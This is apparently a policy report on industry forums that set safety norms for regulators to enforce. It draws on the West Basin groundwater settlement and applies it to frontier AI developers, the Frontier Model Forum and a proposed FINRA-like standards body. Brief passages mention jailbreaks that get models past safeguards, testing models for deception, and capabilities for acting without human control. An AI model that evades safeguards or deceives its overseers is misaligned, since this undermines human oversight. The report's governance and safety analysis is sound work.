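# Voluntary industry forums that set AI safety norms for public regulators to enforce

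## What the arrangement is and what problem it addresses

Competing companies sometimes agree on safety rules in a private body and leave it to a court or government agency to make the rules binding or punish violators. This division of labor has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence, where the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) are negotiating common safety standards while governments decide how much of the work to take over.

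A small fishery shows how the tasks can be divided. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, describes how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped fighting over the best spots in their waters. Members of the local cooperative began experimenting in the early 1970s and, after more than a decade of trial and error, settled on a list of named sites. Each September the fishers drew lots for the sites, and every day each fisher moved on to the next one. They all endorsed the list and deposited it with the mayor and the local gendarme. The fishers wrote the rules themselves, and Ostrom thinks no official could have done so without staff who fished there for a long time. The officials' acceptance and a national law that let cooperatives make local arrangements gave the agreement legitimacy. The fishers also did the policing, since whoever had a good site that day would be there early in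 the morning to catch an intruder.

In this report, a forum is a non-governmental body where parties negotiate the rules that will bind them. It has no legal power of its own. The parties produce a norm, which is an agreed statement of what members must do or avoid, before any law makes it binding. The enforcing body is the court, agency or other public authority that makes the norm binding or punishes its breach. A backstop is the public power that will act if the private arrangement fails. It can affect negotiations even when nobody uses it, because members know it exists.

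### Between self-regulation and agency rules

Under pure self-regulation, companies write the norms and no public authority enforces them. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III launched in December 2026 with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in attendance. The principles were not designed to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Australia's government, by contrast, plans to legislate safety duties for frontier developers and to propose a new regulator to enforce them, with "significant penalties" for breaches, as the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

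The arrangement lies between these two and comes in several forms. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry, usually under a public agency's supervision. AI proposals most often copy FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which does this for American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In co-regulation, law sets the goal and the legal consequences, and private parties help write the detailed rules. A forum can also only negotiate an agreement, then hand it to a court or a legislature.

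AI already has bodies and documents at various points along this range. The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among its members, which in April 2026 included every major frontier developer except xAI, according to Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 without government oversight. The European Union's AI Act provides for a code of practice that providers may voluntarily follow to show that they meet their legal duties. In the White House Accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have made commitments to the US administration on internal controls and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with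 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the first deadlines for these commitments.

### Two developers and a month of testing

Companies can all want a rule and still break it. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model ready and can either test it for a month or release it at once. The industry has discussed a similar period. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers share models with a standards body for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first and later a condition of entering the US market. The payoffs below use Ostrom's numbers for two herders sharing a meadow. They are units of profit, with A's listed first, and their ranking matters much more than their exact values.

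| | B tests for a month | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for a month** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A releases early** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If company B tests, company A earns 10 by testing too and 11 by releasing early, because it reaches customers a month ahead. If B releases early, A loses 1 by testing and breaks even by releasing early. Early release is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and earn nothing, although each could have earned 10 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* applies the term to AI companies. Wildeford argues that a company that skips safety work moves faster and spends less, which pressures others to skip it too. Anthropic described its own position similarly when it gave up a safety guarantee for new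 models. In a statement quoted by Thomas, the company said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Many industry standards do not have this incentive structure. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, separate safety and environmental norms from technical standards for this reason. A company gains more from using a common file format as more of its rivals adopt it, so a widely used format needs little policing. A company that spends a month on testing gets no such benefit when its rivals do the same, and the table shows that skipping the testing is most profitable when the rival complies. The success of technical standards bodies is therefore weak evidence that companies will keep following a safety forum's norms.

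With more than two companies, some may not sign. Suppose A and B agree to test and a third developer, C, stays out. C is a free rider if it releases early while benefiting from the public trust that the others' testing sustains. It is a holdout if it refuses to join on principle or to get better terms, such as a one-week test for its own models. A free rider is content for the agreement to go ahead without it, while a holdout may want a different agreement or none. A holdout has the most leverage when the others will not commit unless everyone signs.

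The severity of this problem depends partly on how many members the group has. According to Ostrom's summary, the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group will not act for their common benefit without coercion or some other special inducement. He thought very small groups might, and left the question open for medium-sized groups, which he defined by how noticeable each member's actions are. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA. On Olson's reasoning, that size is fairly favourable to cooperation, but only if rivals can see whether a company really tested its model, which they cannot tell from a release date alone.

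### What a forum adds, and what it cannot

A forum can help even without legal power. Its members can tell one another which tests they run and for how long. They can replace their separate ideas of what counts as enough testing with one shared rule, and each can come to expect the others to follow it.

Expecting the rival to test changes nothing in a single round, since a developer that is certain of it still earns 11 by releasing early. The expectation does help if the two developers face the same choice with every new model. If B responds to an early release by never waiting again, A gains 1 unit now and gives up 10 in every later round. This deters A only if B notices the breach and A cares about the later rounds. Wildeford warns that a defector may capture a technological lead or critical market share. A company that believes the next model will settle the race has little reason to worry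 about retaliation afterward.

If a public body fines every early release 2 units, releasing early earns 9 against a rival that tests and −2 against one that does not, while testing still earns 10 and −1. Testing is now better in both cases. A and B could write the same fine into a contract, but they would need a court to collect it if one of them refused to pay. The contract also would not bind C, because only a public authority can impose a duty on a company that has not agreed to it.

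The enforcing body also has to fine the right company. Suppose it fines an early releaser with probability *y* and mistakenly fines a developer that did test with probability *x*. A company then does better by testing only if *y* − *x* is greater than one half. If the body errs equally often in both directions, it must judge more than three in four cases correctly for its fines to change what companies do. Larger fines relax the condition (with a fine of *F* units, *y* − *x* must exceed 1/*F*), but they also make each mistake more costly to an innocent company. The enforcing body therefore needs good information, most of which the companies hold.

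The practical reason for joining an industry forum to a public regulator is that the forum can set norms and the regulator can enforce them. Ostrom sketches a version of the herders' game in which the herders negotiate their own contract and an outside enforcer holds them to it. She does not consider this a cure-all, because the herders may misjudge how many animals the meadow can carry, their monitoring may break down, and the enforcer may promise to act and then be unable to.

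### Four steps from norm to penalty

Abbott and Snidal divide regulation into rule making, promotion and implementation, monitoring, adjudication and sanctions. Most of the schemes they study stay voluntary because private bodies lack the authority to make binding law. When a public body will enforce the rules, the process is easier to think of as four steps: agreement, legal effect, checking and sanction.

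To reach agreement, the companies have to negotiate who takes part, what the norm requires and which models it covers. "Test before release" is too vague to enforce, but a more specific norm might be enforceable, such as "Run these tests for 30 days on any model above this threshold."

The agreed text can become legally binding if a legislature writes it into a statute, a court enters it as a judgment, or an agency approves it as the rule of a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Negligence law can also give it legal effect, more slowly but without new legislation. Wildeford notes that courts often ask what similar companies do when they decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, so a safety practice that has become common in an industry can count against a company that ignored it.

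Checking means finding out whether companies comply. The forum's staff, outside auditors, an agency or rival companies can do it, and they differ in what they can see and in how much they would gain from ignoring violations. In the numerical example, checking determines *y* and *x*, so a statute with heavy fines and no inspectors may achieve less than a reader would expect from its text.

Sanction covers both deciding that a company broke the norm and imposing a consequence. Expulsion from a forum may matter little to a company that can trade just as well outside it. A fine or a ban on releasing the model is harder to ignore, but only a public authority can impose either without the company's consent.

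### The case for the arrangement and the case against it

Supporters first argue that industry has expertise that regulators lack. Thomas, who wants Congress to create a supervised self-regulatory organization for AI, points out that sound rules depend on details of training methods and safety evaluations that are proprietary or known only to people inside the companies. Public hiring and salary rules make it hard for an agency to recruit those people, while a private body can pay market wages and borrow staff from its members.

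A related argument is that legislatures move too slowly to keep rules current, since a rule written for one generation of models may need substantial revision for the next. Thomas cites American finance, where a self-regulatory organization's minor rule changes take effect on publication and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

Companies are also less likely to spend years fighting a rule in court or in Congress if they helped negotiate it, because they have already judged that they can live with it. Wildeford adds that a practice companies have tried voluntarily gives lawmakers evidence that it works before they impose it on everyone. He cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and federal rules later built on them.

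The first objection to the arrangement is that the payoff table counts only the developers' profits, not the harm an unsafe model might do to other people. A and B could agree on a three-day test that suits them both but barely protects the public, and a public body that enforced it would only make it look respectable. Griffin (2023), then a vice-president at the software organisation Mozilla, made two complaints about that year's voluntary commitments in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*. The first was that, without penalties or a watchdog, nothing held companies to their promises. The second was that large companies had dominated the talks while academics and civil society groups were largely absent. A public enforcer would address the first complaint but not the second.

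Companies that write safety rules together may use them to disadvantage other competitors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" and spoke of "moat digging", according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance costs add little to the barrier to entry. That seems right about cost, but it doesn't address a rule that would prohibit a whole way of doing business, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.

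Supporters find accountability the hardest objection to dismiss. Voters can remove legislators and courts can overturn agency decisions, but a forum answers first to its members. Thomas concedes that a body of perhaps a dozen companies, each with great political influence, would concentrate power, and he wants independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also argues that the companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment would be an improvement. That may be true, but it depends on whether the agency is willing to overrule the companies it relies on for information. Industry leaders disagree about who should hold authority. Hassabis proposed a standards body backed by the US government, funded by developers and overseen by a board with an independent majority, whereas Amodei, as TechCentral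 reports, argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

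## How water users near Los Angeles agreed limits that a court enforced

The best-documented case of a public body enforcing a forum's agreement concerns the groundwater under the suburbs of Los Angeles. West Basin is an aquifer, a body of water-bearing sand and gravel, on the Pacific coast. Around 1950 it supplied about 250,000 people. Cities, private water companies, oil companies and farms all pumped from it. Between 1945 and 1961 the users negotiated a pumping limit for each user, and a court then imposed the limits on every party to the case. Ostrom (1965), in *Public Entrepreneurship*, reconstructed the bargaining from minutes, court papers and letters. Blomquist (1992), in *Dividing the Waters*, compared West Basin with seven other basins and followed the results to 1990.

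### Why everyone kept pumping

Overdraft means taking more water out of a basin than flows back in. State engineers later found that continuous overdraft had begun in West Basin in 1920. Over the 1930s and 1940s, an average of about 24,400 acre-feet of fresh water entered the basin each year, and by 1952 users were pumping about 90,000 a year. (An acre-foot, enough to cover one acre to a depth of one foot, is about 1.2 million liters.) Overdraft empties wells. Near a coast, once pumping pulls the water level below sea level, seawater also moves inland through the aquifer and ruins the wells it reaches, starting with those closest to the beach.

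A user who noticed the salt still had little reason to pump less. Blomquist and Ostrom (1985) point out in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* that other users would extract whatever one user left in the ground. Groundwater was also cheap. By Ostrom's figures, it cost less than $10 an acre-foot to produce in 1952, while treated Colorado River water from the Metropolitan Water District, the regional wholesaler, cost $20.

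The law gave users a further reason to pump. *A Flexible Framework* (2018) explains that for most of its history California had no comprehensive permit system for groundwater, and rights emerged from lawsuits. In the 1940s nobody in West Basin could be sure which doctrine a judge would apply. An older line of cases might give some users full rights and others none. The parties in Raymond Basin, further inland, had settled on a newer approach called "mutual prescription", which gave everyone who had been pumping from an overdrawn basin a right based on how much they had pumped in the past.

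Under that rule, a user who pumped more now could claim more later. Blomquist found that users in neighboring Central Basin responded by pumping as much water as they could use. In West Basin, annual pumping rose from 60,000 acre-feet in 1945, when the lawsuit over rights began, to more than 90,000 in 1952. Ostrom thinks the lawsuit probably intensified the race to pump. A similar response is likely when future limits are to be based on past behavior and the cutoff date takes years to settle.

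### The lawsuit and the association

California Water Service Company had considered suing alone. Its attorney, Kenneth Wright, had watched the city of Pasadena carry the costs of the Raymond Basin case as the only plaintiff, and he advised the company to find partners. On October 24, 1945, it filed suit together with the Palos Verdes Water Company and the city of Torrance. The three plaintiffs asked the court to determine everyone's rights and to limit total pumping to the safe yield, the amount users can take each year without running the basin down. The complaint named 151 defendants, and in 1949 the judge ordered 340 more parties into the case, for a total of about 500.

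The forum was the West Basin Water Association, which the users set up soon after the suit began. Members' dues and votes were proportional to the water they pumped, so the largest producers had the most say. Blomquist counts nineteen large producers that did 84 percent of the pumping in 1950, and 232 small ones that did 5 percent. For Olson's reasoning about group size, the relevant group was therefore closer to nineteen users than to 500.

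The parties could not bargain seriously until they had figures that none of them could dismiss as an opponent's. In July 1946 the judge appointed the state's Division of Water Resources as a neutral referee to investigate the facts, and the association organized seventeen engineers to help collect data. The referee mapped the basin, estimated how much water flowed in and reconstructed each party's pumping back to 1932. The work took more than five years and cost the litigants $171,536, about $70,000 more than the highest estimate.

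The referee's draft report of February 1952 alarmed nearly everybody because it recommended a limit of 30,000 acre-feet, two-thirds below current pumping. The parties filed thirty-eight objections. The strongest came from the Dominguez Water Corporation, the largest producer, which argued among other things that the referee had overstated the danger from seawater and had no authority to recommend limits. Still, the parties now shared one set of pumping records. A full trial would have put even those at risk, because the judge could have reopened any finding, including whether West Basin was a separate basin.

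By the end of 1952 the lawsuit was seven years old and the litigants had agreed on very little. The association's president, Ben Haggott, asked the major producers' attorneys and engineers to form a settlement committee, with five members from each profession. Ostrom emphasizes the members' double role. They still represented their clients, but they also answered to the association for reducing pumping. Until then, each attorney's safest course had been to demand concessions from others and offer few, but the committee started from the assumption that every user would give something up. It is hard to say how much the double role achieved by itself, since the committee also had the referee's figures and faced the prospect of a two-thirds cut.

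### An agreement that waited for enough signatures

The committee had to agree on a figure between 30,000 and 90,000 acre-feet. Most producers thought the upper figure was too high, and most would have preferred a trial to the lower one. The association also sought state pressure on its own members. It had a bill introduced in the legislature, which in 1953 authorized the referee to ask a court for a preliminary injunction (a temporary order) to restrict pumping during a long case. Haggott explained that this was necessary because the committee might not agree on voluntary cuts in a reasonable time.

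The engineers first surveyed the large producers and concluded that users could cut pumping by 25 to 30 percent without serious economic harm, as long as those who could not get imported water could buy pumping allowances from others. They then looked for a legal formula that would produce a cut of about that size. For producers who pumped more than 100 acre-feet a year, rights totaled 44,387 acre-feet if based on use up to 1945 and 63,728 if based on use up to 1949. The committee adopted the later date, which gave a total near the middle of the bargaining range. A party's right became the highest amount it had pumped continuously over any five-year period before October 1949, unless it had later stopped for five years.

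Moving this date from 1945 to 1949 raised the rights of industrial users by about 60 percent and those of private water companies by 23 percent, so the users who had expanded fastest during the lawsuit gained most from the settlement. The total was also generous. The rights of all 472 remaining litigants added up to 67,789 acre-feet, about a quarter less than they were pumping in 1952 but more than users had taken in 1945, when the plaintiffs sued over the overdraft.

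Signing still carried a risk. A company that pumped 4,000 acre-feet a year and cut this by a quarter would have paid over $10,000 a year extra for imported water at 1952 prices. If it acted alone, it would have reduced an overdraft of some 65,000 acre-feet by just 1,000, which its neighbors could then have pumped themselves. The committee therefore added a condition that nobody who signed had to cut anything until the holders of 70 percent of the rights had signed as well. Blomquist and Ostrom call such an arrangement a contingent contract. It protected willing users from cutting back alone, but it did not restrain users who never signed, such as the city of Hawthorne, which kept increasing its pumping.

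Blomquist's book gives the threshold as 70 percent of the rights, whereas the 1985 article gives it as 80 percent of the parties. The book is more plausible. Ostrom counts only forty-six signatories, who held 82.5 percent of the rights but were roughly a tenth of the litigants, far short of 80 percent. Because the committee counted rights, a few dozen large producers could put the agreement into force and the many small ones could not block it.

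A 1951 change in the law also helped. Before then, a user who switched to imported water might have lost the right to the groundwater it stopped pumping. With the association's support, the legislature declared that users who switched would keep their rights. Users signed fairly quickly once the text was ready, and on February 16, 1955, Judge Arnold Praeger approved the agreement and ordered the signers to abide by it until the litigation ended.

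### From interim agreement to judgment

The signers kept to the agreement. In the first year they cut their pumping by 25 percent, to 53,684 acre-feet, and they held it at about 53,000 a year until 1961. The agreement let a user exceed its right by up to 10 percent if it made up the excess the following year. According to Blomquist, only one signer went beyond that margin without making it up.

The basin itself did less well. Water levels in the southeast rose ten to fifteen feet in the first year, but elsewhere they kept falling, though more slowly. By 1961 salty water lay under about 8,000 acres, some 1,300 more than in 1955. Ostrom describes the signers as gambling with the sea. If they had cut pumping to the safe yield, they would have borne the full cost of keeping the seawater out. Instead they chose a much higher limit and hoped that someone would build a barrier along the coast that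 property owners would help pay for. The high rate of compliance is therefore only partial evidence of success, because the limit was acceptable to the users but too high to protect the basin, at least without other measures.

Their restraint also benefited people outside the agreement. Fresh water flowed into West Basin from Central Basin, across an underground ridge, because the water level was higher in Central Basin. As West Basin's users pumped less and Central Basin's pumped more, the difference in levels shrank and less water crossed the ridge. By 1958, water in some places was flowing from West Basin into Central Basin.

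The parties still needed a final judgment. In 1957 Judge Praeger discovered that he owned stock in one of the companies and disqualified himself, which voided all of his orders, including the one behind the interim agreement. A new judge, George Francis, reinstated them in July 1958. In 1959, after four years of uneven results against seawater intrusion, the state engineers serving as referee issued a second report. It dropped the limit of 30,000 acre-feet and instead recommended the limits that the users had set in the interim agreement.

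The final settlement also required signatures from parties holding a threshold share of the rights, this time 75 percent. By May 1960 twenty parties with about a third of the rights had signed, and by June 1961 fifty-six parties with 82 percent had. The trial on July 21, 1961, lasted a few hours. Judge Francis adopted the parties' text almost unchanged and signed the judgment in August. It gave ninety-nine parties rights to a total of 64,064 acre-feet a year, which they could sell or lease, and it prohibited every party in the case, including those that had refused to sign, from pumping more than its right. Appeals ended in April 1964, when the California Supreme Court declined to review the case.

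Nearly 200 parties gave up or disclaimed their rights while the interim agreement was in force, most of them rights to tiny amounts of water. In a second lawsuit, the seven largest producers sued 120 others who had not been part of the original case, to stop them from acquiring rights. Many of these quit pumping rather than pay to defend a small claim. Blomquist has no doubt that the litigation pushed some small pumpers out, but he notes that production was already highly concentrated before it started, so the large producers' share changed less than the number of users did.

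### Measuring the pumping and paying for more water

Judge Praeger appointed the Division of Water Resources as watermaster, the official who administers a court's division of water. The Division already had everyone's pumping history from its work as referee. From March 1955 it recorded how much each party pumped and published the results every year, so every user could see whether the others were keeping to their limits. It also ran an exchange pool, where parties with more groundwater rights than they needed offered the surplus to those who were short. The parties paid half the cost in most years and the state paid the rest. In 1990 the total was $208,298, or 67 cents for each acre-foot of water the parties used. Pumping had stayed near or below the combined limit since 1961, and the court had not sanctioned any party for repeated violations.

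The limit was still about twice the natural supply. To make up the difference, the West Basin association and its counterpart in Central Basin helped write a 1955 state law on replenishment districts. They then collected more than 100,000 signatures for a local vote. In November 1959 voters approved the Central and West Basin Water Replenishment District by four to one.

The district taxed every acre-foot that users pumped, at $3.19 in 1961 and $70 by the late 1980s. It used the money to buy imported water, and later reclaimed wastewater, which the county spread on the ground upstream to soak into the aquifer. The county also injected fresh water through a line of wells near the shore to form an underground barrier against seawater. The injected water cost about $10 million a year at early-1990s prices, but injection and spreading together let users pump 64,000 acre-feet a year from a basin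 with a safe yield of about 30,000.

The users held pumping to a stable limit well above the safe yield, and a public program supplied water to make up the difference. The figures in Blomquist's later book contradict his 1985 report with Ostrom that their statistical tests showed pumping had come down to the safe yield. By his account, new seawater intrusion had effectively stopped, although about 600,000 acre-feet of older seawater remained trapped behind the barrier, in roughly a fifth of the basin's usable storage.

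| Body | What it did | Who paid | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Basin Water Association (private forum) | Brought producers together, drafted the settlements, pressed for new state laws | Members, by amount pumped | Bind anyone |
| Superior Court | Appointed the referee, made the settlement an order, bound the parties who had not signed | Litigants paid for their lawyers and the referee | Measure pumping itself |
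| Watermaster (state water agency) | Recorded and published each party's pumping, ran the exchange pool | The parties and the state | Set the limits |
| Replenishment district (elected board) | Taxed pumping, bought water to refill the basin and hold back the sea | Everyone who pumped | Allocate pumping rights |

### Raymond Basin and Central Basin

Raymond Basin had fewer users than West Basin and one dominant city, and its parties settled faster. Pasadena sued alone after a long attempt to reach a friendly agreement failed. A committee of seven then worked out a settlement from the referee's figures. A dominant user can find it worthwhile to start a case at its own expense, whereas the first user to act in West Basin looked for partners. Raymond Basin's users also limited themselves to the safe yield, though this required a much smaller cut than it would have in West Basin. One large producer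 still refused to sign and appealed. A state appeals court overturned the judgment in 1947, and the California Supreme Court restored it in 1949. In the meantime, nobody in West Basin knew whether the model they were following was legal.

Central Basin was larger than West Basin, with about 750 well owners in 1950, but again fewer than twenty of them did most of the pumping. They formed an association modeled on West Basin's and hired the same man, Carl Fossette, to run it. After reading West Basin's referee report, they decided to avoid a lawsuit over rights, since it would be slow and expensive and might end in a drastic cut in pumping. They chose to import water instead, expecting that users would then pump less. Blomquist shows that pumping kept growing after Colorado River water began to arrive through the new local district in 1955. The annual overdraft rose from 77,000 acre-feet in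 1950 to 149,200 in 1960.

In the late 1950s, Central Basin had a forum and an alternative supply but no binding limits, and its pumping rose, while the signers next door had all three and reduced their pumping. This is the closest the basins come to a controlled comparison. Central Basin's users eventually went to court too. The replenishment district, now called WRD, has published an outline of their judgment, which has the familiar parts: a watermaster, an order carried over from an interim agreement, and continuing supervision by the court.

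Practice seems to have made the process quicker. In 1959 Central Basin's users and the city of Long Beach sued upstream users in the San Gabriel Valley over the water that flowed down to them. Each side chose five lay negotiators, who mostly kept their lawyers and engineers out of the room. One engineer from each side worked on a joint study of the flows, and in September 1963 the negotiators stayed in a Long Beach hotel until they agreed. A court confirmed the agreement in 1965. The case had taken about six and a half years and cost $585,000, while West Basin's had taken nearly three times as long.

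Californians still use the method. An appeal opinion on FindLaw describes a recent case in the Las Posas Valley. The trial court first determined the basin's safe yield, then allocated most of the rights according to a settlement that a majority of the parties supported.

### What explains the result

Blomquist and Ostrom start from a theoretical model in which fishers share a fishery and police one another without any institutions. The model works only if the fishers are identical, know everything about the fishery and can detect overfishing without effort or expense. Real users don't meet these conditions, so Blomquist and Ostrom ask which institutions could take their place. They attribute West Basin's success to five. Users could get reliable information about the basin and each other's pumping, and they had a forum in which to talk. They could also divide the costs in a way that most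 of them thought fair, make enforceable contracts that took effect only if enough others joined, and have someone monitor the outcome.

Of these, shared information has the strongest evidence, since the parties in West Basin and on the San Gabriel River made little progress until they had a common set of figures. The evidence for fair cost-sharing is weaker. The referee first based its fees on average pumping since 1932, which hit long-established producers hardest, and some small users refused to pay. The court had to change the formula in 1961 so that users paid according to the rights they had received.

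Blomquist gives more credit to the public institutions around the users, which let them go to court, ask the legislature for a new kind of district and hold an election to create one. He still calls the result self-governing, which is fair in that the users designed nearly all of it. But they relied on the state for the facts, the monitoring, the taxing power and the order that bound holdouts, and their association probably would have achieved little without that support.

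Several questions remain open, partly because the basins are few and not really separate cases. Kenneth Wright and several of the engineers on West Basin's settlement committee had worked on the Raymond Basin settlement, and Fossette ran associations on both sides of the San Gabriel dispute. When a group copies another's solution with help from the same people, its success is weaker evidence than an independent one. Blomquist also studied the Mojave River basins, in the desert to the northeast, and treats them as a failure. Users there had access to the same state's courts and legislature, so that access isn't enough. With only eight basins, though, it is difficult to say which missing condition made the difference.

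The agreement was also easier to run because water can be metered and the aquifer stays in one place. A watermaster can record how many acre-feet a well produces and compare the total with the limit in a judgment. No comparable meter shows how thoroughly an AI company has tested a model. A city or refinery that disliked its limit could buy more rights, import water or stop pumping, but it could not move the basin to another state, and one court had authority over all the wells.

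The case does not show how much the threat of a harsher limit mattered, because it came at about the same time as an affordable alternative. When the association set up its committee in 1952, the referee had just proposed the two-thirds cut, and most large producers already had access to imported water. Central Basin's experience suggests that imported water alone would not have reduced pumping. There was no basin where users faced the threat with nowhere else to get water.

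The users also had time to reach an agreement. The trapped seawater in West Basin moves inland by about 300 feet a year. The salt did lasting damage during the sixteen years of litigation, but most of the basin was still usable when it ended.

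## How AI companies negotiate common safety standards

Before AI developers can agree on how much testing is enough, they have to decide what counts as a test, which models need one and which companies get a say. Some of them have discussed these matters in the Frontier Model Forum since 2023. In 2026 three of the Forum's founders began planning a second body, which would set standards.

### What the companies have to settle first

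Before developers A and B from the earlier example can turn the month of testing they wanted into a norm, they have to decide who belongs to their forum. If they admit only companies with good safety records, the companies that worry them most will stay outside. If they admit everyone, many small developers could outvote the few that train the largest models. West Basin's association gave members votes in proportion to the water they pumped. An AI forum could do the same with spending on computing power, but then the companies facing the most testing would have the most control over the testing rules.

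The companies also have to say which models the rule covers. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum defines "frontier" for its own membership as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. This threshold rises as better models come into wide use. If the best model that has been in wide use for a year scores 60 on a set of tests, a new model that scores 65 is a frontier model today. But if a rival model that scores 80 comes into wide use this month, a new model that scores 75 a year from now will not count.

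A threshold that rises as models improve suits a membership rule, which is meant to bring together the leading companies. It suits a safety rule less well, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model is released. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but covers more companies every year.

Agreeing on a threshold achieves little unless companies also agree on how to run the test, including the number of tries, the tools and the time allowed. Suppose companies A and B agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. A gives its model one try at each task, and B allows ten. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each try will solve about 10 percent of the tasks under A's procedure and, if the tries are independent, about 65 percent under B's (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The same model would therefore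 need extra safeguards at B but not at A.

Members also have to decide what to tell one another. A company gives up little by reporting a jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model past its safeguards, and its rivals may have the same weakness. Reporting what its next model can do, however, shows rivals how far ahead it is. Competition law also limits what rivals may discuss.

Voting rules affect how strict the norm will be. If three founding companies decide by majority, two of them can impose a test that the third cannot accept, and the third may leave. If they need unanimity, the norm will be about as strict as the least willing company allows. A board with a majority of independent experts takes the decision away from the companies, though whoever appoints the experts can still influence it. A body that depends on fees from the companies it tests may also hesitate to fail their models.

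### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023 in a joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. They wanted it to advance safety research, develop evaluations and benchmarks, and build a public library of solutions that could support industry standards. The founders also planned a charter, an executive board and an advisory board with members from varied backgrounds, according to *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*, a summary of the launch by the consultancy Access Partnership.

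Later that year the four companies appointed Chris Meserole as the Frontier Model Forum's executive director and created a fund to help outside researchers evaluate frontier models. The companies and several philanthropic donors contributed more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Amazon and Meta joined afterward. Meserole (2026) listed six member firms when he testified to a congressional subcommittee in June.

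To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership* also lists a record of commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute. These conditions are sensible for a working group, but they admit the companies that have already accepted the case for caution. A developer that rejects that case can stay outside and release models as before.

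The Frontier Model Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports, and lists workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and companies' own safety frameworks. In February 2025 it published a brief on thresholds for those frameworks, and in March one on preliminary tiers for reporting biological safety evaluations. A norm would have to settle both subjects, among others. The briefs are advisory, so members can still test in other ways.

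Its most concrete agreement concerns information. In March 2025 all the member firms signed a text on what they would share with one another, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them, including who may be behind them.
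- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, hacking or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's staff spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to define the scope of voluntary information sharing, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A binding rule on testing would presumably take longer to settle than this agreement among a handful of companies.

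The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the companies have used the agreement to exchange information including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Outsiders have little to check this account against. A 2025 comment on a discussion site, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement is not public, so its writer could not tell whether or how the members enforce it.

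Developers may also share information with governments. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives the example of a company telling an agency about a new capability or about early findings from its own attempts to break a model. Such exchanges can be informal, and the two sides agree on what is useful to share. The Forum asks for clearer frameworks and protections so that companies will share more.

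The Forum does not lobby, but it publishes comments on government plans. None of the work described here obliges a member to test a model or delay a release.

### The Hassabis proposal and the Treasury plan

The push for something stronger followed a clash with the US government. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Amazon researchers had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to TechCentral. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but disabled both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to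 Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the government's moves excessive.

The episode made a negotiated settlement look more attractive, as the referee's draft report had in West Basin. The water users had a figure to bargain against, but the developers could not tell in advance what would satisfy the government. A published procedure therefore had some value in itself for the developers.

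In mid-July, Hassabis published a proposal for a standards body modeled on FINRA. Reviews would be voluntary in the first stage and mandatory for the US market in the second. He had spent months briefing the administration, rival companies and European officials, so the June dispute can't be the only cause of the proposal, but the dispute gave him a receptive audience.

The body would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from models that act on their own. These reviews could begin up to 30 days before release. The body would develop its test protocols with government agencies and national laboratories, and the second stage would follow once those protocols had proved effective. The rule would cover every frontier-class model, open or closed, from any country, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems.

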